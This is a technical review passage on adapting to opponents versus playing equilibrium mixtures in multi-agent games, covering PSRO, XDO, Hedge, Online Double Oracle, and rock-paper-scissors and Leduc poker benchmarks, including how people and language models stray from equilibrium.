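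The equilibrium mixture's positive return also depends on the population. In a symmetric game, every policy with positive probability in the equilibrium earns 0 against the mixture. The mixture can earn a positive return only against the other policies, such as early ones that later policies have learned to beat. If the opponents had included only policies with positive probability in the equilibrium, the mixture would have averaged 0.

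### Does the time before commitment explain the difference?

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the games. Each bid in goofspiel directly affects the result, while players in running-with-scissors can interact for a while without committing to a strategy.

Part of the goofspiel result supports this. The uninformed policy identified its opponents more accurately as the game went on, but still earned much less than the informed one against uneven mixtures. It seems to have learned something useful only after the most valuable cards were gone.

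However, a goofspiel player can sometimes learn enough from one low bid. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to be either of two policies in the population. The matcher, from the earlier example, bids 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The conceder, which beats the matcher, bids 1 for the most valuable card and then 5, 4, 3, 2 for the rest.

The player can start by bidding 2:

- If the bid loses, the opponent is the matcher. The player bids 5, 4, 3 and 1 for the remaining cards, wins three of them and ties the last. It finishes 4 points ahead.
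- If the bid wins, the opponent is the conceder. The player bids 1, 5, 4 and 3, loses only the card worth 4, and finishes 7 points ahead.

This player averages a lead of 5.5 points. A player who knew the opponent from the start would average 6, and the best fixed order of bids (2, 5, 4, 3, 1) averages 4. Adapting therefore provides three quarters of the gain from knowing the opponent in advance, even though every bid counts toward the score. The value of adapting in goofspiel depends on which policies are in the population, how clearly an early result separates them, and when players commit.

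The two games differ in other ways that could affect the comparison. Running-with-scissors players can see their opponent and the items it has taken, whereas goofspiel players see only wins and losses. The right counter may also be worth more in one game than in the other, and the two populations may contain different numbers of weak policies. In both games, the adaptive policy faced opponents from the population it had trained against, so it had already encountered every behaviour it needed to recognise.

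### An experiment that would isolate it

A researcher could test the explanation by varying the deadline for choosing an item in running-with-scissors. Every episode would last 500 steps, with no early tagging. The player could look around but not collect anything until step *k*, when it would have to choose rock, paper or scissors and would immediately receive a standard load of that item, so that choosing later wouldn't leave it with a smaller inventory. The opponents, the map, the player's view and the scoring would be the same for every *k*.

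The experiment would compare three policies at deadlines such as 0, 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps:

- a mixture that draws its item before the episode, with equilibrium probabilities
- an adaptive policy that starts with equal probabilities, trained separately for each deadline
- a policy that knows from the start which opponent it faces.

At a deadline of 0, the adaptive policy has no evidence, so any lead over the mixture must come from an unbalanced set of opponents. If Liu and colleagues are right, the lead should grow with *k* and approach the lead of the policy that knows its opponent. A second version could hide the opponent and immediately replace every item it takes. The player would have the same time but much less evidence, so its lead should stop growing.

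The closest later studies don't vary how long a player can watch before a single confrontation. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games for systems with several learning agents, has one-shot and repeated versions of running-with-scissors. In the repeated version, a player can learn from earlier confrontations.

*Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) separates learning within an episode from learning between episodes, in games where the players' interests only partly conflict. Agents that began each episode treating the other players' possible goals as equally likely missed early opportunities while they worked out the actual goals. Agents that couldn't update during an episode relied on past episodes and often misjudged the current one. The complete method, which learned both within and between episodes, adapted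 best. This shows that agents do worse when information arrives late, but the experiments did not vary how late the players could decide.

In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2026) studied two players competing for food on an 11-by-11 grid. One version of their agent includes a network that predicts where the opponent is heading. They varied how far the players could see, how closely packed the food was and the opponent's goal.

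On a map with seven scattered pieces of food, the predicting agent collected 0.64 more pieces per game than the ordinary agent when players could see two squares away, and 0.41 more when they could see five. These figures are for the more stable of two training methods, against the opponent from training. With the prediction blanked out during play, the predicting agent collected 1.10 fewer pieces with the shorter view and 0.48 fewer with the longer one, so it relied on the prediction more when it could see less. Some of this loss may have come from giving the network an input that never occurred in training.

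Prediction added little where the food was closely packed and both agents trained well, because a player who lost the race to one piece could soon reach another. It also added almost nothing against an opponent who followed the player around, because that opponent's plans depended on the player's own, which the player already knew.

With the less stable training method and the longer view, the predicting agent's lead was 1.50 pieces, and 0.84 of this remained after the researchers blanked out the prediction. Much of the benefit therefore came from better training and did not require the agent to infer anything about its opponent during play. The same check in running-with-scissors would show how much of the uninformed policy's lead comes from what it observes. Petran and Edelkamp ran only three training runs per setting and did not test an equilibrium mixture.

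### One draw at the start or a choice at every decision

Drawing one policy at the start causes another difficulty in long games, because the number of possible policies grows much faster than the number of decisions. A deterministic policy specifies an action for every situation the player might face, so with three actions in each of ten situations, there are 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 deterministic policies.

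*XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small game. Player 1 chooses one of two tables, and both players then play one round of rock-paper-scissors there. Player 2 needs a move for each table, so it has nine deterministic policies, such as "rock at the first table, paper at the second". The researchers ran PSRO 150 times with exact best responses and random starting populations. In 122 of the runs, PSRO added all nine policies for player 2 before it finished.

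An equilibrium needs only three of the nine policies. Player 2 can choose rock at both tables, paper at both or scissors at both, with probability 1/3 each. Player 1 can't exploit the matching moves because player 1 plays at only one table. PSRO usually adds the other six policies too, because each new policy only has to beat the current mixture and need not be one of these three.

Their alternative, *extensive-form double oracle* or XDO, lets a player combine parts of different policies. It repeats three steps:

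1. In each situation, allow every action that at least one policy in the population would take there.
2. Solve the game with only these actions, choosing separate probabilities for each situation.
3. Find a best response to the solution for each player, and add it to the population.

If player 2's population contains "rock at both tables" and "paper at both tables", XDO can also use rock at one table and paper at the other. PSRO would have to add that combination as a new policy. Adding "scissors at both tables" gives XDO every action it needs.

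Each XDO iteration except the last makes at least one new action available in some situation. The number of iterations therefore can't exceed the number of distinct situations, including those that end the game, whereas the best known limit for PSRO grows exponentially. In Leduc poker, XDO was less exploitable after 7 iterations than PSRO was after 150.

These counts overstate the saving, because XDO solves a larger game at each iteration. XDO is most useful when an equilibrium needs only a few of the actions in each situation. If it needs most of them, solving the original game directly may be faster. For large games, McAleer and colleagues use a neural version that chooses which policy from the population acts at each decision. The neural version also beat PSRO in their tests, but by less than the exact version did, because solving the restricted game took up much of the training.

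*Conflux-PSRO* (Huang, Lian and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar choice at each decision to train stronger best responses. In its example, a person tries to reach a shelter before a faster monster catches them. The person is caught if they follow either of two policies throughout, but reaches safety by starting with one and switching to the other at the right moment. The monster always chases in the same way, so the person gains by combining the policies and doesn't need to learn anything about the monster. After training, the method compresses the combination into one policy and adds it to the population.

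### Kuhn's equivalence

Despite XDO's advantage, Kuhn's theorem shows that a player who draws one policy at the start can do everything that a player who randomises at each decision can. If players remember all their own moves and observations, every mixture over complete policies has an equivalent policy that randomises at each decision, and vice versa. Two such strategies are equivalent if they produce the same probabilities for everything that can happen, whatever the opponent does.

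To convert a mixture, let σ(*i*) be the probability of drawing policy *i*. Let *m*(*i*, *s*) be the probability that policy *i* would make all the player's own earlier moves on the way to situation *s*. The equivalent policy takes action *a* in that situation with probability

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> σ(*i*) *m*(*i*, *s*) P(*a* | *i*, *s*) / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> σ(*i*) *m*(*i*, *s*),

where P(*a* | *i*, *s*) is the probability that policy *i* takes action *a* there. This is Bayes' rule applied to the player's own policy, as if the player had forgotten which one it drew and had to work it out from its past moves.

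The ten-round mixture of always rock, always paper and always scissors is equivalent to a single policy that chooses each move with probability 1/3 in the first round and then repeats it. If the first move is rock, for example, only "always rock" could have produced it, so every later move must also be rock. The watcher, who plays whatever beats the last move, still wins the last nine rounds. Randomising at each decision protects the player only if the later choices are unpredictable.

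The reverse conversion can require a very large population. To match a player who randomises evenly among three moves in each of ten rounds, a mixture needs at least 59,049 deterministic policies, one for each possible sequence of moves. A single policy that randomises its own moves would be enough, but PSRO does not particularly favour finding it, because some deterministic policy is always among the best responses to a given mixture.

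The theorem fails when players forget. Suppose a player has to make the same move twice but can't remember its first move. If it draws a policy before the game, it can play rock both times in half of its games and paper both times in the other half. If it instead chooses each move separately with the same probabilities, its two moves will differ in half of its games.

### Equilibria that scout

An equilibrium of the full game can contain adaptive policies. In the scouting model, suppose that the signal is free and the opponent can't influence its errors. Countering the signal then earns (3*q* − 1)/2 on average whether the opponent has rock, paper or scissors. If the accuracy *q* is at least 1/3, no policy can earn more against an opponent who chooses evenly among the three moves, so this payoff is the value of the game and countering the signal is an equilibrium policy. With an accuracy of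 0.6, it guarantees an average of 0.4, whereas an equal mixture of always rock, always paper and always scissors averages 0.

PSRO can discover such policies without a separate method for modelling opponents. *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the single-network method, used the PSRO rule to train a population for running-with-scissors. The first three policies specialised in rock, paper and scissors. An equilibrium mixture of the three would be safe if players had to choose at once, but the fourth policy beat the mixture by learning to watch its opponent before collecting. The equilibrium then shifted entirely to the fourth policy, and the fifth learned to deceive it.

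The equilibrium mixture's lower return in the simplex-NeuPL comparison doesn't show that equilibrium policies can't adapt, because the population included a policy that watches its opponent and another that counters that policy by deception. A likelier reason for the lower return is that each policy learned to respond to the equilibrium mixture over the policies before it, which may have left out many of the test opponents. The uninformed adaptive policy, in contrast, had learned to respond to all eight.

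## How many rounds are played against the same opponent

A player who faces the same opponent for many rounds can use the early ones to learn the opponent's habits and the rest to exploit them. Learning an obvious habit produces a net gain within two rounds, but a slight one can take hundreds of rounds to confirm.

### From two rounds to hundreds

Suppose the opponent plays the same move in all *K* rounds of a match, and that move is equally likely to be rock, paper or scissors. An adaptive player expects 0 points in the first round, sees the opponent's move, and wins every round after that, so it expects *K* − 1 points. The equilibrium player expects 0 points however long the match lasts. Adapting therefore gains nothing in a one-round match and 999 points in a 1,000-round match.

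Against an opponent who plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, the best reply is paper. It wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 points per round. A player who knew about the bias would expect to gain 100 points in 1,000 rounds.

Detecting the bias reliably takes hundreds of rounds. In 200 rounds, an opponent who randomises uniformly plays rock about 67 times, with a standard deviation of about 7. The biased opponent plays it 80 times on average, two standard deviations more. A player who treats a count of 80 or more as evidence of bias will therefore miss the biased opponent about half the time. Catching nearly all such opponents with the same two-standard-deviation threshold takes about 800 rounds.

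If the player plays the equilibrium for 200 rounds and then switches to paper, it gains nothing in a 200-round match and 80 points in a 1,000-round match. An opponent with half the bias takes four times as long to detect, and the player then gains half as much per round.

The player can adapt before it has proof. If it knows that the opponent favours one move in this way, but not which one, it can play whatever beats the opponent's most frequent move so far. After one round, this earns only 0.01 per round on average, but it earns about 0.055 after 50 rounds and about 0.089 after 200. Over the first 200 rounds, the player gains about 13 of the 20 points available, while a player who waits for proof gains none.

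Waiting to adapt makes sense for a player who is less sure what kind of opponent it faces, because equilibrium play is safe while the evidence is weak. *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2022) describes a poker program that plays an equilibrium strategy until it has enough observations to exploit its opponents. Li and Huang's certified responses also depend on having enough evidence, which is why they departed from equilibrium against more opponents in longer matches.

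### Hedge

A player with no prior over opponents can still learn during a match, and can limit what the learning costs. Hedge, an algorithm from the 1990s, does this for a player with *N* policies and a match of *T* rounds:

1. Give every policy a score of 0.
2. In each round, draw a policy with probability proportional to *e*<sup>*η* × score</sup>, where *η* is a small positive number called the learning rate.
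3. After the round, add to each policy's score what it would have earned against the opponent's actual move.

The player starts with every policy equally likely. It then gradually raises the probability of policies that would have done well, without needing to know why they do well.

Suppose the three policies are rock, paper and scissors, the match lasts 100 rounds, and the opponent always plays rock. With the learning rate recommended below, the probability of paper rises from 1/3 to 0.78 after ten rounds and 0.95 after 20. Hedge scores about 92 points. A player who knew that the opponent always repeats its first move would score 99 on average. Hedge scores about 7 points less because it must allow for the possibility that the opponent will change.

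Its losses are limited against every opponent. Let *W* be the sum of *e*<sup>*η* × score</sup> over all policies, and let payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

- *W* starts at *N* and ends at no less than *e*<sup>*η* × best score</sup>, because the best policy is part of the sum.
- In a round where Hedge expects to earn *x*, *W* grows by a factor of at most *e*<sup>*ηx* + *η*²/2</sup>. This follows from a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma.

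Combining the two shows that Hedge's regret, the gap between the best policy's total and its own expected total, is at most ln(*N*)/*η* + *ηT*/2. The first term is large if the player learns too slowly, and the second if it overreacts to recent rounds. The sum is smallest when *η* = √(2 ln(*N*)/*T*), which makes the regret at most √(2*T* ln *N*). *Periodicity in Hedge-myopic system and an asymmetric NE-solving paradigm* (2024) gives half this bound for losses between 0 and 1, a range half as wide.

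This also protects the player against strong opponents. The value of the game here is what a player limited to the *N* policies can guarantee. An equilibrium mixture over those policies would have averaged at least that much against the opponent's moves. A mixture earns the average of what its policies earn, so at least one of them must have done as well as the mixture. Hedge does almost as well as the best policy, so its average payoff falls short of the value by at most √(2 ln(*N*)/*T*).

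For eight policies, the largest possible shortfall is:

| Rounds | Largest shortfall per round |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.645 |
| 100 | 0.204 |
| 1,000 | 0.064 |

An equilibrium mixture over the same policies has no shortfall at any length. Hedge's guarantee is nearly useless in a ten-round match, since no player can lose more than 1 per round anyway. In a 1,000-round match, the player risks at most 0.064 per round for the chance to exploit any opponent that one of its policies beats.

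Adding policies increases the risk only slightly. A player needs 416 rounds to bring the limit down to 0.1 per round with eight policies, and 1,382 with a thousand.

Against the earlier opponent who plays rock 40% of the time, paper earns 0.1 per round. With three policies, Hedge can fall short of paper by at most √(2 ln(3)/*T*) per round, which is less than 0.1 only when *T* is at least 220. Hedge is therefore guaranteed a profit after about 220 rounds, which is roughly how many the earlier calculation required to distinguish the bias from chance.

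### What the player has to see

Hedge needs the payoff every policy would have earned in each round, not only the payoff of the one it played. Freund and Schapire (1996) explicitly assume this in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*. Their learner doesn't need the payoff matrix in advance, but after every round it receives the loss it would have suffered with each row.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who sees the opponent's move can work out what each of its other moves would have earned, but in poker this usually isn't possible. If the opponent folds, for example, the player sees its own winnings but not what it would have won by betting less.

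*Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995) adapts Hedge for a player who sees only its own payoff. The algorithm, Exp3, sometimes picks a policy uniformly at random so that it keeps trying all of them. It divides each payoff by the probability of having chosen that policy, to make up for the rounds in which it chose another. The average payoff still approaches the value of the game, but more slowly. According to a later bound, regret grows with √(*TN* ln *N*), compared with √(*T* ln *N*) for Hedge. Leaving constants aside, a player with eight policies therefore needs about eight times as many rounds as with Hedge to reach the same accuracy.

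Using a small number of policies helps here. *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* describes how Bard and colleagues prepared a handful of exploitative poker strategies from a database of over 8.4 million hands with all the cards visible. During a match, an algorithm related to Exp3 chose among them. The method did well at limit hold'em against programs that weren't in the database.

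As Auer and colleagues point out, regret is also hard to interpret if the opponent reacts to the player, because the opponent would have moved differently against another policy. The limit on how far the player can fall short of the game's value still holds. However, *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (2023) shows that in games with two actions per player, an opponent who knows it faces Hedge can do better than the value.

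### Online Double Oracle

Hedge can choose only among the policies it starts with, and in a large game it can't keep a score for every possible policy. Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Online Double Oracle*, let the population grow during the match instead. Each player who uses their method starts with one policy and repeats four steps:

1. Choose among the policies in the population with Hedge, and play a round.
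2. Average the opponent's play since the population last grew.
3. Find the best response to that average among all the policies in the game.
4. If this response is new, add it to the population, reset all the scores to zero and start a new average.

Against an opponent who always plays rock, a player who starts with only rock ties the first round and adds paper. It then shifts towards paper and never needs to consider scissors.

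PSRO also adds best responses, but it trains them against an equilibrium mixture over its own population, so it doesn't learn from the opponent it faces. Online Double Oracle trains them against that opponent's play so far. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) similarly contrasts Online Double Oracle with XDO, which solves each restricted game to a chosen accuracy before adding anything, while Online Double Oracle makes only one learning update. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) extended the online method to games with several moves.

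If the population has *k* policies at the end of a match of *T* rounds, and payoffs range from −1 to 1, the player falls short of the best policy in the whole game by at most √(2*k* ln(*k*)/*T*) per round. For eight policies and 1,000 rounds, this bound is 0.18, almost three times the bound for a player who had the same eight from the start, because Hedge restarts every time the population grows.

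In theory, this limit is lower than the one for Hedge over every policy in the game only if the game has more than *k*<sup>*k*</sup> policies. For a final population of eight, that is about 16.8 million. Large games have that many, but in smaller ones the online method's main advantage is that it tracks fewer policies.

The guarantee is useful only if *k* stays small, and Dinh and colleagues did not prove that it does. In their experiments with random games, *k* levelled off as the game grew, as long as the equilibrium still needed only a few strategies. They acknowledge that in the worst case the method has to add every strategy. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) established an exponential worst case for the original double oracle method, which is another reason not to assume that the population will stay small in an unfamiliar game.

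Finding a best response after every round is also slow, since training one for a complex game can take hours or days. One variant adds a policy only if it would have outscored the existing ones by a large enough margin since the population last grew. The required margin rises with the square root of the number of rounds. With losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is 10 points after 100 rounds. This variant trains fewer policies, and its average regret still falls towards zero.

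Dinh and colleagues tested whether the method exploits weak opponents by running it in Kuhn and Leduc poker against an opponent limited to 20 deterministic strategies. The online learner soon reached a positive average payoff and did better than PSRO, whose payoff hardly changed. The learner's lead later shrank slightly, probably because the opponent was also learning with a version of Hedge.

### A benchmark of 1,000 rounds

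*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) directly tests how much a player can gain in a long match, using 43 hand-written programs, or bots, from competitions that Darse Billings ran around 2000. Each match lasts 1,000 rounds. The bots see all the moves so far but not who their opponent is. Eighteen are simple opponents supplied by the organiser, such as one that always plays rock, and the other 25 are competition entries.

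The benchmark has two measures:

- **Population return** is the average number of points a player wins per match against a bot drawn at random from the 43.
- **Within-population exploitability** is the average number of points that the most damaging of the 43 bots wins from the player per match.

Subtracting the second from the first gives an aggregate score. The main results are:

| Player | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Aggregate score |
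|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, winner of the second competition | 288.15 | 3.65 | 284.50 |
| Iocaine Powder, winner of the first | 255.00 | 5.00 | 250.00 |
| PopRL, a network trained against the bots | 258.00 | 10.98 | 247.02 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | 201.00 | 45.80 | 155.20 |
| Best regret-minimising learner | 164.77 | 16.27 | 148.51 |
| Uniform random play | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
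| Q-learning with a ten-round memory | −0.52 | 8.62 | −9.14 |

Uniform play is the equilibrium, and it won nothing from any opponent, even the bot that always plays rock. The exploitability of 9.31 that the paper lists for uniform play is due to luck in the sampled games. Greenberg won 288 points per match, and no bot in the population could win more than about 4 from it.

The paper reports an aggregate score of 8.10 for Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and describes this as the best score among its baselines. That score is the result of a sign error, because the calculation adds exploitability instead of subtracting it. The correct score is −9.1, slightly worse than uniform play.

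Greenberg builds on Iocaine Powder, which makes several predictions of the opponent's next move. Some come from how often the opponent has played each move, and others from what followed similar sequences earlier in the match. For each prediction, Iocaine Powder also has strategies for an opponent that is predicting Iocaine Powder's move or expecting to be predicted. It then follows whichever strategy would have won the most so far. Hedge also uses past results, but it randomises among the strategies.

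The watcher from earlier sections, which plays whatever beats its opponent's last move, is also one of the 43 bots. It lost an average of 475 points per match, and the bot that did best against it won 997. In a long match, opponents have plenty of time to work out a crude adaptive rule.

Both measures have limitations. A few very weak bots strongly affect the average return. The language model won two thirds of its points from six bots, including the watcher and the one that always plays rock. The exploitability figure counts only the 43 bots, none of which was built to beat a particular opponent. When Lanctot and colleagues trained attackers against each bot, the attackers won an average of 420 points per match, compared with 316 for the best attacker within the population. An opponent who could run a copy of a bot that never randomises would win every round.

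### More memory needs more rounds

Lanctot and colleagues also tested four regret-minimising algorithms related to Hedge. In the basic version, each algorithm chose among rock, paper and scissors based on each move's past results. They then gave the algorithms more memory by running a separate learner for each of the nine possible outcomes of the previous round, or for each of the 81 possible outcomes of the previous two rounds.

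Another version used a single learner but gave it nine options. Three were the ordinary moves, and six were rules based on the last round, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's previous move.

The table gives the range over the four algorithms. The last column gives the most that Hedge could lose in 1,000 rounds with the same options.

| What the learner distinguishes | Population return | Within-population exploitability | Hedge's limit |
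|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 to 67 | 22 to 35 | 47 |
| The last round, with nine separate learners | 165 to 178 | 48 to 91 | 141 |
| The last two rounds, with 81 separate learners | 171 to 175 | 100 to 155 | 422 |
| The last round, with one learner and nine options | 157 to 165 | 16 to 24 | 66 |

Remembering one round roughly tripled the return, because many bots react to the previous round. Remembering two rounds added almost nothing and made the learners easier to exploit. In a 1,000-round match, each learner gets an average of 111 rounds if there are nine learners and 12 if there are 81. The single learner with nine options won almost as much as the nine separate learners and lost far less in its worst match-up, because it could use all 1,000 rounds to compare its options.

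### People and language models over 300 rounds

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) compared how quickly people and language models learn in 300-round matches. The opponents were 15 bots. The human results came from an earlier experiment with 411 people. The simpler bots each had a rule for choosing the next move based on the last round or so, and followed it 90% of the time.

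Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 reached a nearly optimal win rate against most of the simpler bots sooner than people. By the end, people won about as often as these models, so the models' advantage came mainly from the early rounds. In a much shorter match, people would have had less time to catch up. Nobody learned to exploit the most complex of these bots, even in 300 rounds.

A longer match didn't help every model. GPT OSS 120B won less often as the match went on, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't make good use of a long history.

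They contrast their results with a 2024 study of ten-round matches, in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 played no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people. They attribute the difference to progress in language models. That probably explains much of it, but their matches were also 30 times as long, and ten rounds are too few to recognise many of the patterns. Testing the same models at both lengths would show how much each factor matters.

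### Opponents missing from training

A network can also learn to exploit the 43 bots before the match begins. Lanctot and colleagues trained one with IMPALA, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, against a randomly chosen bot in each match. The network had a memory, so it could identify the kind of bot it was facing. It won about 220 points per match.

When networks were trained against 33 bots and tested on the other ten, over 50 different choices of the ten, the return fell to between 120 and 130. That is still far above the 0 of uniform play, so much of what the networks learned applied to unfamiliar opponents. But over 40% of the gain depended on having met the same bots in training. Training the network to identify its opponent as well as beat it raised the return against unfamiliar bots by about 11 to 16 points.

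PopRL trains the same network to also identify its opponent. In some matches, the opponent is one of the 43 bots, and in the rest it is another PopRL network, which learns to exploit any weakness it finds. PopRL achieved a return of 258 with an exploitability of 11, close to the two competition winners. However, Lanctot and colleagues tested it on the same 43 bots it had trained against, so the score doesn't measure how well it would do against new ones.

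### Equilibrium mixtures of programs and of networks

None of these results rules out an equilibrium mixture whose policies adapt during the match. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) built such mixtures in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, using an otherwise ordinary PSRO loop in which a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes each new policy as a computer program. The model receives the rules and either the code or a description of the programs in the current mixture, then writes a program intended to beat them.

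In one version, the model revises a losing program up to ten times. In another, an evolutionary system called AlphaEvolve generates and tests many variations. Hennes and colleagues ran each version for 20 iterations, then tested the final equilibrium mixture on the 43 bots. They did the same for ordinary PSRO, which used IMPALA to train neural networks with memory.

| Final equilibrium mixture | Population return | Within-population exploitability |
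|---|---|---|
| Programs with repeated revision | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Programs from AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Neural networks from ordinary PSRO | −108.9 | 423.2 |

The programs adapt during the match, and the best single one won 238.3 points. It combines 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next move and gives more weight to those that have recently been right. It also tries to infer how the opponent is predicting its moves. Its score probably overstates its strength a little, since Hennes and colleagues picked it by its results on the same bots.

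The mixture of neural networks was weak and exploitable. It lost an average of 109 points to the bots and 423 to the most damaging one. A player who chose moves at random would have done better on both measures.

Solving the payoff matrix exactly couldn't prevent this, because the mixture is safe only against policies in its own population, and poor training fills that population with weak opponents. Readers can therefore infer little about a player's strength from the term "equilibrium mixture" unless the best responses in its population are good.

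Neural networks can play this game well despite this failure. IMPALA reached a return of 220 when it trained directly against the bots. In PSRO, it never met the bots and had to learn from opponents produced by the same training. As Hennes and colleagues acknowledge, the language model had an advantage because it had probably read about rock-paper-scissors strategies before writing any programs. The comparison therefore shows how much the quality of the policies matters, but not that programs are always the better way to represent them.

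Finding better best responses didn't always increase exploitation either. AlphaEvolve searched much harder for programs that beat the current mixture, but the resulting mixture won only a third as much as the one from repeated revision. Hennes and colleagues explain that PSRO soon gives weak opponents little or no weight, so a thorough search produces programs that are robust against strong opponents rather than programs that exploit weak ones. AlphaEvolve's lower exploitability fits this explanation, but the results varied too much between runs to be sure the difference is real.

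They also tested the method in 100-hand matches of Leduc poker, against a near-exact equilibrium strategy and two very simple players. One of these always calls, and the other folds whenever it can. The average winnings per match were:

| Player | Against equilibrium | Against the caller | Against the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs from AlphaEvolve | −4.4 | 110.3 | 42.0 |
| Neural networks from ordinary PSRO | −58.4 | 57.7 | 40.7 |
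| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | 62.1 | 57.4 |

In Leduc, unlike rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium strategy profits from bad opponents without adapting. Against the caller, the programs still won 48 more than the equilibrium strategy did, though they lost slightly when they played the equilibrium strategy itself. Against the folder, they won 15 less than the equilibrium strategy did, although the folder's habit is just as easy to spot. The 100 hands of evidence therefore helped only where the programs had a good response to the opponent's habit. The neural mixture again did worse than the equilibrium strategy against every opponent.

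## How far opponents stray from equilibrium and from the population

An adaptive policy outperforms an equilibrium mixture only if the opponent makes errors worth exploiting and the policy has learned how to exploit them. The second condition usually depends on whether the population it trained against contains a policy similar to the opponent.

### Where adapting began to pay in Leduc poker

StratFormer, the transformer that Caen and colleagues built for games with hidden information, is a good test of how large the errors must be, because they calculated the exact exploitability of every opponent it faced. The network receives one entry for each decision by either player. Each entry lists what the player can see, such as its own card and the pot size, and how often the opponent has folded, called and raised so far, overall and in four narrower situations. One output gives the network's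 own next action, and the other predicts the opponent's.

In the first phase of training, the agent mostly plays an equilibrium strategy while it learns to predict opponents. In the second, it learns to imitate a blend of the equilibrium strategy and the best response to the current opponent. The equilibrium strategy has a weight of 0.35 when the opponent is in equilibrium, falling to zero once the opponent's exploitability reaches 0.40 big blinds per hand.

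The researchers created the opponents by shifting the probabilities of an equilibrium strategy in one of six directions, such as towards calling. The network trained against 50 of these opponents and then played 12 new ones, with a mild and a strong shift in each direction, in three runs of 3,000 hands. The table compares its winnings, in big blinds per hand, with those of an equilibrium player dealt the same cards.

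| Opponent | Exploitability | Gain over equilibrium play | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | −0.050 | not given |
| Passive, mild | 0.15 | −0.058 | 0.050 |
| Over-caller, mild | 0.23 | −0.171 | 0.025 |
| Loose and aggressive, mild | 0.25 | −0.020 | 0.050 |
| Tight and passive, mild | 0.33 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| Passive, strong | 0.33 | 0.139 | 0.011 |
| Over-folder, mild | 0.34 | −0.021 | 0.025 |
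| Over-raiser, mild | 0.46 | 0.173 | 0.031 |
| Over-folder, strong | 0.48 | 0.084 | 0.045 |
| Over-caller, strong | 0.53 | 0.013 | 0.102 |
| Tight and passive, strong | 0.53 | 0.046 | 0.038 |
| Loose and aggressive, strong | 0.60 | 0.193 | 0.030 |
| Over-raiser, strong | 1.26 | 0.821 | 0.074 |

Adapting lost against all three opponents with an exploitability of 0.25 or below and gained against eight of the nine at 0.33 or above, so it began to help somewhere between those two figures. The exception was the mild over-folder, against which the loss was within the margin of error. Among the nine more exploitable opponents, exploitability was only a rough guide to the size of the gain. Adapting gained 0.139 against the strong passive player, but 0.013 and 0.046 against the two opponents at 0.53.

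By these margins, seven gains and two losses differ clearly from zero, although Caen and colleagues count six gains. Adjusting the margins for having only three runs would make them about 2.2 times as wide. Five gains and the loss to the mild over-caller would still differ clearly from zero.

That loss is the most worrying result. A best response would have won about 0.23 per hand from this opponent, but the network did 0.171 worse than a player who ignored the opponent's habits. Caen and colleagues suspect that the network bluffs too much against someone who rarely folds. They conclude that an accurate model of the opponent is not enough if the policy hasn't learned how to use it.

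The average gain over the 12 opponents is 0.106, but the strong over-raiser accounts for almost two thirds of the total. The other 11 average 0.041.

How the researchers made these opponents also favours adapting. They shifted probabilities only where the equilibrium strategy randomises, and it randomises only between actions that do equally well against an equilibrium player. So none of the 12 makes errors that lose to an equilibrium player, such as calling a bet with the worst card, and an equilibrium player gains nothing from any of them on average. People also make such errors, so the equilibrium player would already profit against them, and the adaptive player would have to beat that profit.

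Some errors also offer little to exploit. The adaptive agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) nearly broke even against an equilibrium strategy in Leduc, but it gained almost nothing from two very cautious opponents, because even a best response to them earns little.

### How people and language models depart from equilibrium

Caen and colleagues chose how far their opponents would stray. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, measured how far language models stray on their own, using a game that Goeree and Holt had earlier tested on people. One player picks a row and the other a column, and each cell gives the row player's prize first:

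| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other indifferent between their two actions. The column player is indifferent only if the row player picks Top half the time, whatever *k* is. If the column player picks Left with probability *q*, the row player is indifferent when *kq* + (1 − *q*) = *q* + 2(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 1/*k*. Raising the row player's prize *k* should therefore change only the column player's behaviour.

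People respond to their own prize instead. With *k* = 8, 96% of Goeree and Holt's row players chose Top. A column player who expected this could always pick Right and average 1.96, compared with 1.5 in equilibrium. (The game is equivalent to a zero-sum game only when *k* = 2, so this extra 0.46 isn't all the row player's loss.)

Foster also cites laboratory studies in which a group's overall frequencies were often close to equilibrium while individuals strayed from it. A player who meets a different person in every round would then find little to exploit, but might find a lot when facing the same person for a long time. Tennis players and penalty takers, who play such games repeatedly for high stakes, come closer to equilibrium.

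The six language models that Foster tested behaved much like Goeree and Holt's subjects. When they reasoned before answering, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies at *k* = 8. At *k* = 2, Gemma 4 picked whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had balanced the order of the actions, so Gemma 4 chose each one exactly 50% of the time overall, but an opponent who knew the order could have predicted every move.

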